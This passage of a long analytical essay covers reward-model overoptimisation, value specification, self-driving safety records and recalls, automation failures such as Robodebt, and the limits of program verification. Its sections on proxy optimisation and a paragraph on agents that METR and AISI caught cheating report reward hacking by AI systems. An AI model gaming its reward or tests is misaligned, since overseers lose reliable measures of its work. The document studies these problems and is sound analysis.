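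The floor at zero limits the damage here. If the floor is low enough, total value falls below any chosen level, provided that the feasible states above each level of value form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that growing gains in one attribute cannot indefinitely offset growing losses in another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that this condition is both necessary and sufficient for the result to hold for every incomplete objective.

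The result assumes that nobody changes the objective while the system runs. If people can revise it at regular intervals in response to the current state of the world, the system can keep producing value. The manager of the recommendation system would only have to notice that diversity is falling and add diversity to the objective in time.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues measured how true performance changes as a language model optimises a proxy. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of responses. They then optimised against the proxies and checked the results against the gold model.

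They used two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses and the proxy picks one. The other method was reinforcement learning. For both, they recorded d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. The best-of-n formula, chosen using data for n up to 1,000, then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

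The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. If the peak came at 100 responses, the gain would not disappear until about 5 million responses, because d grows slowly with n. Reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than best-of-n to produce the same effect, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may give higher scores to longer answers even when they are already too long. Optimisation therefore causes distribution shift itself, by moving the search towards responses that the training data barely covers.

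Larger proxies reduced β, so the gold score fell more gently. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies were hardly better than chance. Surprisingly, optimising a model with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion barely changed the distance at which its gold score peaked or the gap between its proxy and gold scores. A KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping early.

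The gold model is only a stand-in for people, so these curves don't measure any gap between what raters choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues also warned against extrapolating to systems that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

### Later tests of the curves

The same rise and fall occurs when success is measured more directly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) used several reward models to pick answers to school mathematics problems, where each answer is either right or wrong. As the number of candidate answers increased, accuracy rose and then fell. As a remedy, the paper proposes subtracting an estimate of uncertainty from each score, so that an unfamiliar answer needs a higher original score to be chosen.

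*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 as the judge and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the evidence for a peak is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the rise and fall of true reward inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-n. This cannot hold for every imperfect proxy because, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a proxy that adds the same constant to every score is inaccurate but still ranks all answers correctly. Best-of-n then does no harm, however large n becomes. Under other conditions, true reward can fall from the start, or fall and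 then recover. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the answers that the search selects.

The amount of data needed is discouraging. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They also derived an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

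gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the permitted divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the limit and may make the result worse.

In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, the highest gold reward grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion to double the gain. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well as √(log M), so the experiments are better evidence that growth is slow than that it follows this curve.

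Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and replace the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that spreading the same total distance over k rounds would add βd log k to the final score, assuming α and β stayed the same. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found in simulations of repeated training that over-optimisation shrank with each round. The improvement began to level off after three rounds, and the problem never fully disappeared.

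### How much information a safe objective needs

The curves suggest that limited optimisation can be better than none or a great deal. Marklund and colleagues proved a version of this for agents that know their environment and maximise a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between what an agent achieves by pursuing an arbitrary goal and what it achieves by acting without any knowledge. Random behaviour is safe in their model because it takes skill to do something extreme. For example, a grid agent that acts at random would struggle even to get its changes accepted.

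To avoid catastrophe, the objective must contain at least D/p bits of information about what people want. D grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome, and p is the highest probability that a capable agent could bring about any single outcome. The designer does not know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the objective must identify enough safe outcomes for at least one to be possible. If p is one in a million, the objective must contain at least a million times D bits.

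With less information than this, a moderate amount of optimisation can still do better than acting without knowledge. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. It guarantees that, under mild conditions, some objective and level of optimisation will work, but it does not help a developer find them.

The D/p bound assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Human preferences are much more regular, since anyone who knows that people dislike blackouts in Lyon can guess how they feel about blackouts in Osaka. Marklund and colleagues extend the bound to outcomes in groups of equal value, and argue that the requirement would often remain enormous. But that version still rules out generalising from one group to another, which language models appear to do well.

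### Would a capable system understand what people want?

These results assume that the system keeps optimising whatever objective it has. Many people find this implausible, because a system clever enough to run an energy grid should realise that nobody wants a blackout in exchange for fewer outages.

The debate often returns to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), an essay by Yudkowsky about an imaginary "Outcome Pump" that makes a specified outcome more likely. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks the device to increase her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality," because each added condition still allows other disasters.

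The Outcome Pump has no understanding, so the story cannot show that an intelligent system would make the same mistake. Yudkowsky added a note in 2024 saying that the story was never meant to show this. The essay is about how much information a safe goal must contain, and a superintelligence could know all of it without having that goal.

In the loss decomposition, what people want is a fact about the world, so a system that learns it improves its world model P̂ but keeps the same objective Û. A 2017 research agenda from Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a human example: people who learn why natural selection made sex pleasurable do not start to object to contraception.

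Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) accepts this distinction but argues that MIRI had also expected difficulty with an earlier step. Before anyone can make a system care about human values, they need a usable function for judging which outcomes are good. Barnett argues that GPT-4 came close to providing one, because people can ask it to judge an outcome and its moral judgements are nearly as good as an average person's. It also usually does what people mean rather than what they literally say. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares had compared AI to Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods. Barnett did not expect AI systems of the near future to fail dramatically at tasks like that.

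Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human judgements. On this view, the complexity of values matters because it means that few possible goals are right, and describing the right goal well does not make a system prefer it. Another critic wrote that a program could also phone a random person and ask what is good, but that nobody thinks this would solve the problem. Others answered that a stranger would be slow and lack context, while a language model could be part of the system and follow its reasoning. One commenter asked for evidence that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences rather than having them.

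The reward-model experiments apply here because a language model that scores outcomes for another system to maximise is a reward model. Barnett's evidence is mostly about ordinary questions, which GPT-4 answers well. A strong search would look beyond these for outcomes that GPT-4 overrates, so accuracy on ordinary questions does not guarantee a safe result. Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand better-than-human judgement. That is fair for an assistant that carries out everyday requests, but much less so for a system that compares millions of plans and executes the highest-scoring one. In the comments, Vojta Kovarik similarly granted that current language models care about people's preferences but asked whether this would survive much stronger optimisation.

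The agents of 2025 and 2026 provide some direct evidence. The models that METR caught cheating knew that users would not want it, so understanding did not always correct their behaviour. AISI also found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat less. But strict instructions greatly reduced cheating in the audit by Kouremetis, which suggests that the models' understanding of people's wishes had some influence on what they did.

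## Does removing the human operator remove human error?

Developers of self-driving cars have repeatedly presented them as a way to cut road deaths by removing the human driver, as Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication, observed in 2020. The argument usually rests on the statistic that driver error is the last failure in the chain of events in 94 per cent of American crashes. If drivers are at fault in nearly every crash, removing them would seem to prevent almost all crashes.

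The figure comes from a federal survey in which investigators examined 5,471 crashes between 2005 and 2007. For each crash they recorded a "critical reason", the immediate reason for the final event before the crash, which need not be its only cause. *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* (Mueller, 2022) gives the example of a Toyota that was going downhill in the rain when it skidded on standing water and hit a utility pole. The investigators recorded its bald rear tyres as the critical reason, so the crash does not count as driver error, although they also noted that the driver was going too fast for the conditions. Because a critical reason describes only the end of a chain of events, it is a poor guide to how many crashes removing the driver would prevent.

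### Which human errors would a computer avoid?

*What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby, 2020) makes a better estimate from the same survey. All three researchers worked at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers. They sorted the drivers' contributions into five categories: failing to perceive a hazard, mispredicting what others will do, planning or deciding badly, controlling the vehicle poorly, and being incapacitated, for example by alcohol or sleep. Mispredicting another driver is a world-model error, and a clumsy swerve is close to an execution error. Speeding is usually an objective error, because the driver has put arriving early ahead of safety.

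The researchers assumed that self-driving cars would perceive hazards better than people and could not be drunk or asleep. On those assumptions, the cars would prevent the 23 per cent of crashes that involved only perception errors and the 10 per cent that involved an incapacitated driver. (Early reports, such as Axios' *Between the lines on a recent self-driving car study*, gave 24 per cent for perception errors.) The 10 per cent figure is probably low, because the survey covered only crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight, missing the hours when drunk driving is most common.

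The other 67 per cent of crashes could remain. Bad planning or decisions contributed to 41 per cent of all crashes, poor control to 23 per cent and misprediction to 17 per cent, with some crashes in more than one group. Better sensors would not prevent a decision to speed. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) gives the example of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car's software at first had difficulty identifying her. Even after identifying her, it did not predict that she would cross the road, and the car did not take the right evasive action.

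Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a consortium of self-driving companies and researchers, objected that developers already program their cars not to speed or break traffic laws. If cars are programmed this way, about 72 per cent of crashes are avoidable, according to Claims Journal's *Autonomous Vehicle Firms Dispute Insurance Study's Low Estimate of Crash Prevention* (2020). The consortium probably got this figure by adding the 23 per cent of crashes that involved speeding and the 15 per cent that involved illegal manoeuvres to the 34 per cent in the early reports. If so, it is a little high, because the same crash can involve both speeding and an illegal manoeuvre, and a crash that involved speeding might still have happened at a lower speed.

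The two sides disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Mueller and colleagues wrote only that these crashes would persist if designers programmed cars to make the same errors as people. They expected pressure from passengers in a hurry. Automotive Fleet's *Industry Group Disputes IIHS Study on Life-Saving Potential of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports the consortium's reply that no developer had even hinted at letting riders trade safety for speed. Either way, most of the benefit depends on what designers decide, and in 2020 there was little driverless traffic to show what they would do.

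### The driverless record

There is now much more evidence, nearly all of it from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Raw crash counts are misleading because companies had to report any physical contact, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger therefore read the description of every incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They reviewed 736 crashes, including some by other companies' cars, and judged that only 22 per cent would have been reported.

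Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the roughly 200 that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) adds that crashes with injuries were 81 per cent less frequent. The reduction varied by city, from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the cars drove few miles, the rate was 4 per cent higher than for people. The cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40 per cent less often.

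By Waymo's own comparison, its driverless cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same 271.3 million miles to June 2026, and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or deaths (about 3 instead of 58). The size of the advantage depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo's injury-crash rate is similar in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles, but its benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 in San Francisco and only 1.95 in Phoenix, partly because the company adjusts for the streets its cars use most. The San Francisco cars would still have had 66 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers if measured against the Phoenix benchmark, so the benchmark alone does not explain the result.

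These figures can't be compared directly with the 2020 forecasts, which assumed that every vehicle was self-driving, because Waymo's cars share the road with human drivers who sometimes hit them. But even in this mixed traffic, the 68 per cent reduction is about twice what IIHS had expected from perfect perception and sobriety alone, so the designers must have avoided many of the other errors too. The comparisons also exclude freeways and count only crashes, so they miss some of the fleet's worst mistakes in 2025 and 2026, which occurred on freeways or ended without a crash.

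### School buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, some Waymo cars began stopping for these buses and then driving on too soon. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), traces this to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. The software had long included features to keep the cars out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved off to clear the way.

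The old features and the new prediction method each had a sensible purpose, but combining them caused the fault. The software was wrong about blocking the bus, which was a world-model error. It also ranked a clear path for the bus above staying put, which was an objective error, and the repair changed this ranking. Waymo installed the repair on all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault, but no collisions.

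NHTSA had begun investigating on 17 October after media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). In a later message to Waymo, Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, cited 19 documented cases of illegal school bus passings in Austin, Texas. Officials there had asked Waymo to stop driving during school bus pick-up and drop-off times. According to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*, the school district said violations continued after the software updates, including one on 1 December. NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining two more incidents in Austin, from 12 and 14 January 2026.

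In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the repair had worked. The regulator said that most of the incidents it had identified came after the repair, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is hidden and that Waymo reports no citations since March.

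Without the total number of incidents, "most" is a poor guide to the rate. Suppose there were 18 incidents in the nine weeks before the repair and 30 in the year after it. More than 60 per cent would have come after the repair, although the weekly rate would have fallen from 2 to about 0.6. But a complete repair should have ended this kind of incident, so either the repair was incomplete or the later incidents had another cause.

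### Floods, closed lanes and police officers

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed down but kept going. Mueller and colleagues had warned about this type of error, in which the car detects the hazard but responds badly. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, describes an interim remedy that keeps the cars away from faster roads when and where flooding is likely.

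That same month, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, five of them on one day. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Washington Times (2026) quotes one passenger, Elliot Slade, who said the car "started freaking out" as it approached a lane merge. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the problem to putting too much weight on avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. The first is a fault in the car's priorities and the second a fault in its perception. Waymo's remedy addressed both, and also made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo had installed it on all its driverless vehicles by 29 June.

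*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the incursions continued, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none involving collisions or injuries. In another case, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before it can return, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The company has since suspended freeway trips nationwide.

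On 20 November Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and for now the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerns cars that did not always stay stopped when a police officer directing traffic at a junction signalled them to. Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* that police sometimes need drivers to ignore the posted rules and follow an officer's directions instead.

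### Fewer crashes, shared mistakes

All these cars run closely related software, so a design fault tends to affect the whole fleet, much as it affects every copy of a backup unit. Suppose each of N cars makes a certain error on a given day with probability p. The expected number of errors is Np, whether or not the cars tend to fail together. The variance, which measures how widely the daily number spreads around that average, is

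Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between any two cars. With 4,488 cars and p = 1/1,000, the average is about 4.5 errors a day. If the cars fail independently, ρ is zero and the standard deviation is 2.1, so a day with 15 errors would be extraordinary. A correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation to 14.3. Most days would then be quieter than average, and a few would be very bad.

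If every error does the same amount of harm, only the average number of errors matters for minimizing injuries. When harm grows faster than the number of errors, the spread around that average matters too. One car that stops at a junction is a nuisance, but a hundred that stop during the same power cut can block ambulances. Waymo's cars have stopped at junctions during a power outage. Human drivers also fail together, in fog or on New Year's Eve, but a single software update can change overnight how thousands of automated cars behave around school buses.

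A fault that all the cars share can also be fixed with a single repair. Waymo finished installing the school-bus repair on every car 18 days after deciding on it, and nobody could retrain 3,000 human drivers that quickly. This advantage depends on a correct diagnosis, and the closed-lane incidents after June suggest that Waymo's was not fully correct.

So far the reduction in crashes outweighs the known shared faults. By Waymo's figures, its cars had 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than people would have had over the same distance. Shared faults would have had to cause another 55 to cancel this benefit, but no collisions appear in the school-bus filing or the reports on the autumn freeway incidents. This comparison holds only for city streets and past driving. Waymo calculates its confidence intervals as though crashes occurred independently, so they do not account for a fault introduced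 by the next release. A release introduced the school-bus fault after tens of millions of mostly uneventful miles.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Designers' errors can be a major source of operating problems, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noted in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about factories, power stations and aircraft. Designers often see the operator as unreliable and try to remove that person from the system, but this leaves their own errors in place. A driver who misjudges a school bus makes one mistake in one place, while an engineer who gets a priority wrong can cause the same mistake in every car.

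The designer also leaves the operator with the tasks nobody could work out how to automate, usually an arbitrary collection of difficult ones, along with the job of watching the machine and taking over when it fails. People are bad at this job. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The NTSB found that the human supervisor of the Uber car in the Tempe crash had been looking at a phone. The driver-assistance systems now on sale also require constant supervision. According to IIHS, drivers lose focus because the task is monotonous, and many trust the system too much.

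Taking over is also hard because skills fade without practice, and the operator has to use them in unusual conditions, since the automation handles the usual ones. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. It fell into the sea about four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The French investigators, the BEA, reported in 2012 that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly manually at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings.

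Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in operator training, though budgets rarely reflect this. Waymo has removed the driver but still employs people to handle exceptions. After the construction-zone incidents, it expanded what its remote staff could do to help a car, and it plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist inside the car.

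### Robodebt

Automation can also remove the people who check individual cases. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Entitlement to these benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight. The government compared the income recipients had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office, usually as an annual total.

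Before the scheme, an officer who noticed a mismatch investigated it and could require the employer to supply pay records. Under the new system, the recipient had to explain the discrepancy, sometimes for work done years earlier. If the recipient did not reply or could not find the payslips, the system spread the annual income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

A simplified example shows what went wrong. Suppose a benefit pays $550 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar the recipient earns above $100 in that fortnight. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, has no income for the other 13, and correctly receives 13 × $550 = $7,150.

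Her income for the year is $26,000, an average of $1,000 per fortnight over 26 fortnights. Averaging therefore assigns her $1,000 of income in every fortnight when she was out of work. On that income, she would have lost ($1,000 − $100) × 0.5 = $450 of her benefit each fortnight. The system calculates a debt of 13 × $450 = $5,850, when she owes nothing.

The arithmetic is correct, but it is based on the false assumption that people on benefits earn a steady income, which is especially unlikely for those who move in and out of casual work. Averaging can also err in the other direction and make it appear that the government underpaid someone. A man who claims all year, earning nothing in half of the fortnights and $1,000 in the other half, is entitled to $8,450, but averaging his income to $500 a fortnight gives $9,100. The method reliably gives the right total only if income stays on one straight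 section of the benefit schedule, here between $100 and $1,200 in every fortnight.

Officers had sometimes averaged incomes before automation. Automation removed most of the investigation that had accompanied averaging and raised the number of cases from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy put the debts unlawfully claimed from some 433,000 people at about A$1.76 billion. The government had collected about A$751 million of this.

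The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and heard evidence about people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. The commission found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law. The cabinet proposal mentioned neither averaging nor any need for new legislation. The commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route for people to challenge them and published rules that independent experts could examine.

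People noticed the error while the scheme was running. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned senior officials in early 2017 that it was charging people money they did not owe. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that year that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and because the tribunal does not publish such decisions, the scheme continued for more than two years. An officer on each case could have corrected individual debts but not the rule that produced them, which only someone with the authority could change.

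### What the operator adds

The best-known example of a useful operator is Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a Soviet missile-warning centre near Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983. A satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The computer rated the warning highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellite's sensors had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of missile engines. This was a world-model error, like the one caused by the moon at Thule.

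Petrov gave several reasons for this judgement in a 1999 interview with David Hoffman of *The Washington Post*. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, because the other side could still retaliate. The satellite system was new and, he thought, not yet ready for use, and ground radar showed no missiles. The satellite program used none of this information. It checked only whether a bright spot looked like a launch, while Petrov could also draw on what he knew about wars, governments and hastily built equipment.

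Petrov's job was to report, and several more people would have had to act on his report before anyone launched a missile, so the frequent claim that he alone prevented a war goes too far. He also admitted he was far from certain that the warning was false. Still, a system that sent warnings straight to the missile forces would have lost his judgement and the delay it allowed.

Operators can also override a machine that is right. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. Emergency pumps started automatically, as they should have. The operators cut the flow back sharply because a gauge suggested there was too much water, but the gauge measured the level in a different vessel. Part of the core melted. The operators had been taught to fear overfilling, so they acted on a false picture of the plant,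 much as a computer might have done.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were on a collision course above Überlingen, Germany. Both carried equipment that detects such conflicts and gives the two crews opposite instructions, in this case for the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. But an air traffic controller, who was covering two workstations alone and could not see these instructions, had just told the Russian crew to descend. They did so while the cargo crew followed the equipment's instruction. Both crews therefore descended, and the aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

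Petrov had information that the satellite system lacked and several minutes to think about it. The controller had less information than the collision-avoidance systems on the two aircraft, and the crews had less than a minute to decide. International rules now require pilots to follow the collision-avoidance system even when a controller tells them to do the opposite.

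## What does a proof of correctness prove?

When people cannot step in quickly enough to correct a program, engineers want to know before using it that it contains no mistakes. Testing can rarely show this, because even a program that takes just two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, far more than anyone can test. Formal verification aims to cover every input. Engineers express both the specification and the program mathematically, then prove that the program always satisfies the specification. They usually write the proof in a formal language so that another program, called a proof checker, can check every step.

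A proof of correctness can rule out most coding mistakes. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether it can do more.

### Factoring 14

Smith illustrates the problem with a program that factors numbers. The specification is to take a number C and produce numbers A and B such that A × B = C. One program that meets it starts with A = 1, adds 1 to A until A divides C exactly, and returns A and C/A. A short proof shows that this program is correct. The loop stops only when A divides C, so C/A is a whole number and the two answers multiply to C. The loop always stops, because every whole number has a divisor. But 1 divides every whole number, so the program always returns 1 and C. Someone who enters 14, hoping for 2 and 7, gets 1 and 14.

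Smith repairs the specification by ruling out 1 as an answer, but a program that returns −1 and −14 meets the new version. Suppose the next version requires both numbers to be greater than 1, and the program starts at A = 2. It returns 2 and 7 for 14, but for 13 it counts up to 13 and returns 13 and 1, which the specification forbids. An engineer trying to prove this program correct would get stuck proving that B is greater than 1, and would realise that nobody had decided what to do about prime numbers.

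If the engineer decides that the program should report primes as primes, the proof will succeed. The specification still allows 4 and 15 as an answer for 60, which is useless to someone who wanted prime factors. It also allows a program that takes a thousand years to factor a large number.

Smith accepts that attempting a proof often uncovers mistakes like the one about primes, because it forces people to spell out their assumptions. He objects to the word "correctness". A proof shows that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, are compatible, and people can make mistakes in either. He would call this compatibility "relative consistency".

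### The model and the world

Even a specification that captures its author's intentions describes a simplified model of the world. Smith gives the example of traffic lights controlled by metal detectors under the road. Bicycles contain too little iron to trigger the detectors, so cyclists can have trouble getting a green light. Even if engineers proved that the lights respond to every signal from the detectors, the lights would still not respond to cyclists the detectors miss.

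Logic has a precise theory of how a program relates to a model, but Smith argues that there is no comparable theory of how the model relates to the world. A proof that the Thule warning system was correct would therefore have given no reason to expect trouble from the moon. Simulation has the same limit because the simulated world also comes from a model. If the builders forget the moon, the simulated sky will not have one. Similarly, Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS included no false sensor reading.

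A longer specification helps only up to a point. Smith imagines a company ordering refrigerators from an outside supplier. The company specifies the temperature, power consumption, cost and volume, but probably does not think to forbid the refrigerator from flinging out projectiles when someone opens the door. A specification can also be too strict. A refrigerator that must always stay between 3 and 6 degrees violates its specification if the customer unplugs it or puts a working toaster inside. People who read contracts handle such cases with common sense, which a proof checker does not have.

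### The dispute over program verification

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) had earlier attacked the proofs themselves in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a proof because other mathematicians read it, restate it and use it. Mistakes can still survive this process, and Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before anyone found the flaw. De Millo and colleagues predicted that program verification would fail because proofs about programs are so long and dull that nobody would read them.

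De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof with the message "VERIFIED". The programmer would still not know how the program behaves outside the limits its specification assumes. They also feared that engineers would start to remove safeguards. Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, had no special provision for handling run-time errors because its designers expected verified programs not to have any.

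The philosopher James Fetzer objected to verification on different grounds in 1988. He argued that a mathematical proof can be conclusive about abstract objects, but a running program is a physical process, whose behavior can be known only through uncertain, empirical evidence. His article set off a furious exchange of letters. Three critics replied that a physical logic gate is so close to its mathematical counterpart that the difference hardly matters. Barwise tried to settle the dispute the following year in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*.

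Barwise, a mathematical logician, mostly agreed with the critics. Verification is applied mathematics, and a theorem about a program is as trustworthy as any other theorem about a good model of something physical. Models of computers are unusually good because people designed the machines and know how they work, but models of the people who use them are much worse. Barwise therefore distinguished a correct program, which carries out its algorithm, from a correct computer system, which does its job in the real world. Proving that a system is correct would require a reliable model of its users and their surroundings, which Barwise thought would be much harder to produce than a model of the solar system.

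Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, replied to Smith that some programs only do mathematics, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers. The requirement for such a program is a mathematical function, so engineers can state it without a simplified model of the world. They can also allow for faulty hardware by proving that either the hardware has failed or the program does what it should. They can treat operators similarly, by proving that the system behaves safely if its operator follows a stated procedure.

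This is a good answer to the claim that no system can be proved to do what people want, but it helps less with the systems that worried Smith. Ladkin accepts that requirements are the logical weak point, that no similar device protects against a wrong one, and that the match between intention and function cannot be made exact for a missile-warning system or a machine that dispenses drugs. Even for factoring, which is pure mathematics, the first two specifications were wrong. A proof can also depend heavily on its condition about the operator. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to MCAS within three seconds, and that assumption would have fitted easily into such a proof.

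### A verified compiler

De Millo and colleagues were wrong to predict that large verifications would never succeed. Software can check long, tedious proofs, and engineers have since verified several substantial programs. One is CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into processor instructions. If CompCert successfully compiles a program whose behaviour the C language defines, its proof guarantees that the resulting instructions behave as the source program does.

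Testers gave randomly generated programs to CompCert and ten other compilers and found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert. They found bugs in the optimisation stages of every other compiler, but none in CompCert's, which its developers had verified. They spent about six years of processor time trying to make a later development version of CompCert produce wrong code, without success.

The early mistakes were in unverified code or in the proof's assumptions. In one case, an unverified part of CompCert mishandled a comparison between −1 and a number that was either 0 or 1, so a function returned 0 instead of 1. CompCert's developers responded by verifying more of that part. In another case, CompCert produced an instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field, because the formal description of the processor had left out the size limit. Ariane 5's engineers had similarly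 left a 16-bit conversion unprotected, but this time the next program in the chain rejected the instruction.

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) reviews the bugs found in CompCert and two extended versions of it. None were in the verified parts. Most were in the last stage, where unverified code expands the instructions and prints them as text. One version printed "and" instead of "nand", which gives the opposite result. The mistake went unnoticed because programs rarely need that instruction.

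A more worrying group of mistakes concerned registers, the small stores in which a processor keeps the values it is working on. CompCert's formal description listed which registers certain operations overwrite, and some of the lists were incomplete. This apparently did no harm, because the compiler never kept anything important in the registers left off the lists. But a developer could have added an optimisation that did, proved the new compiler correct with every step of the proof valid, and still released a compiler that produced wrong code.

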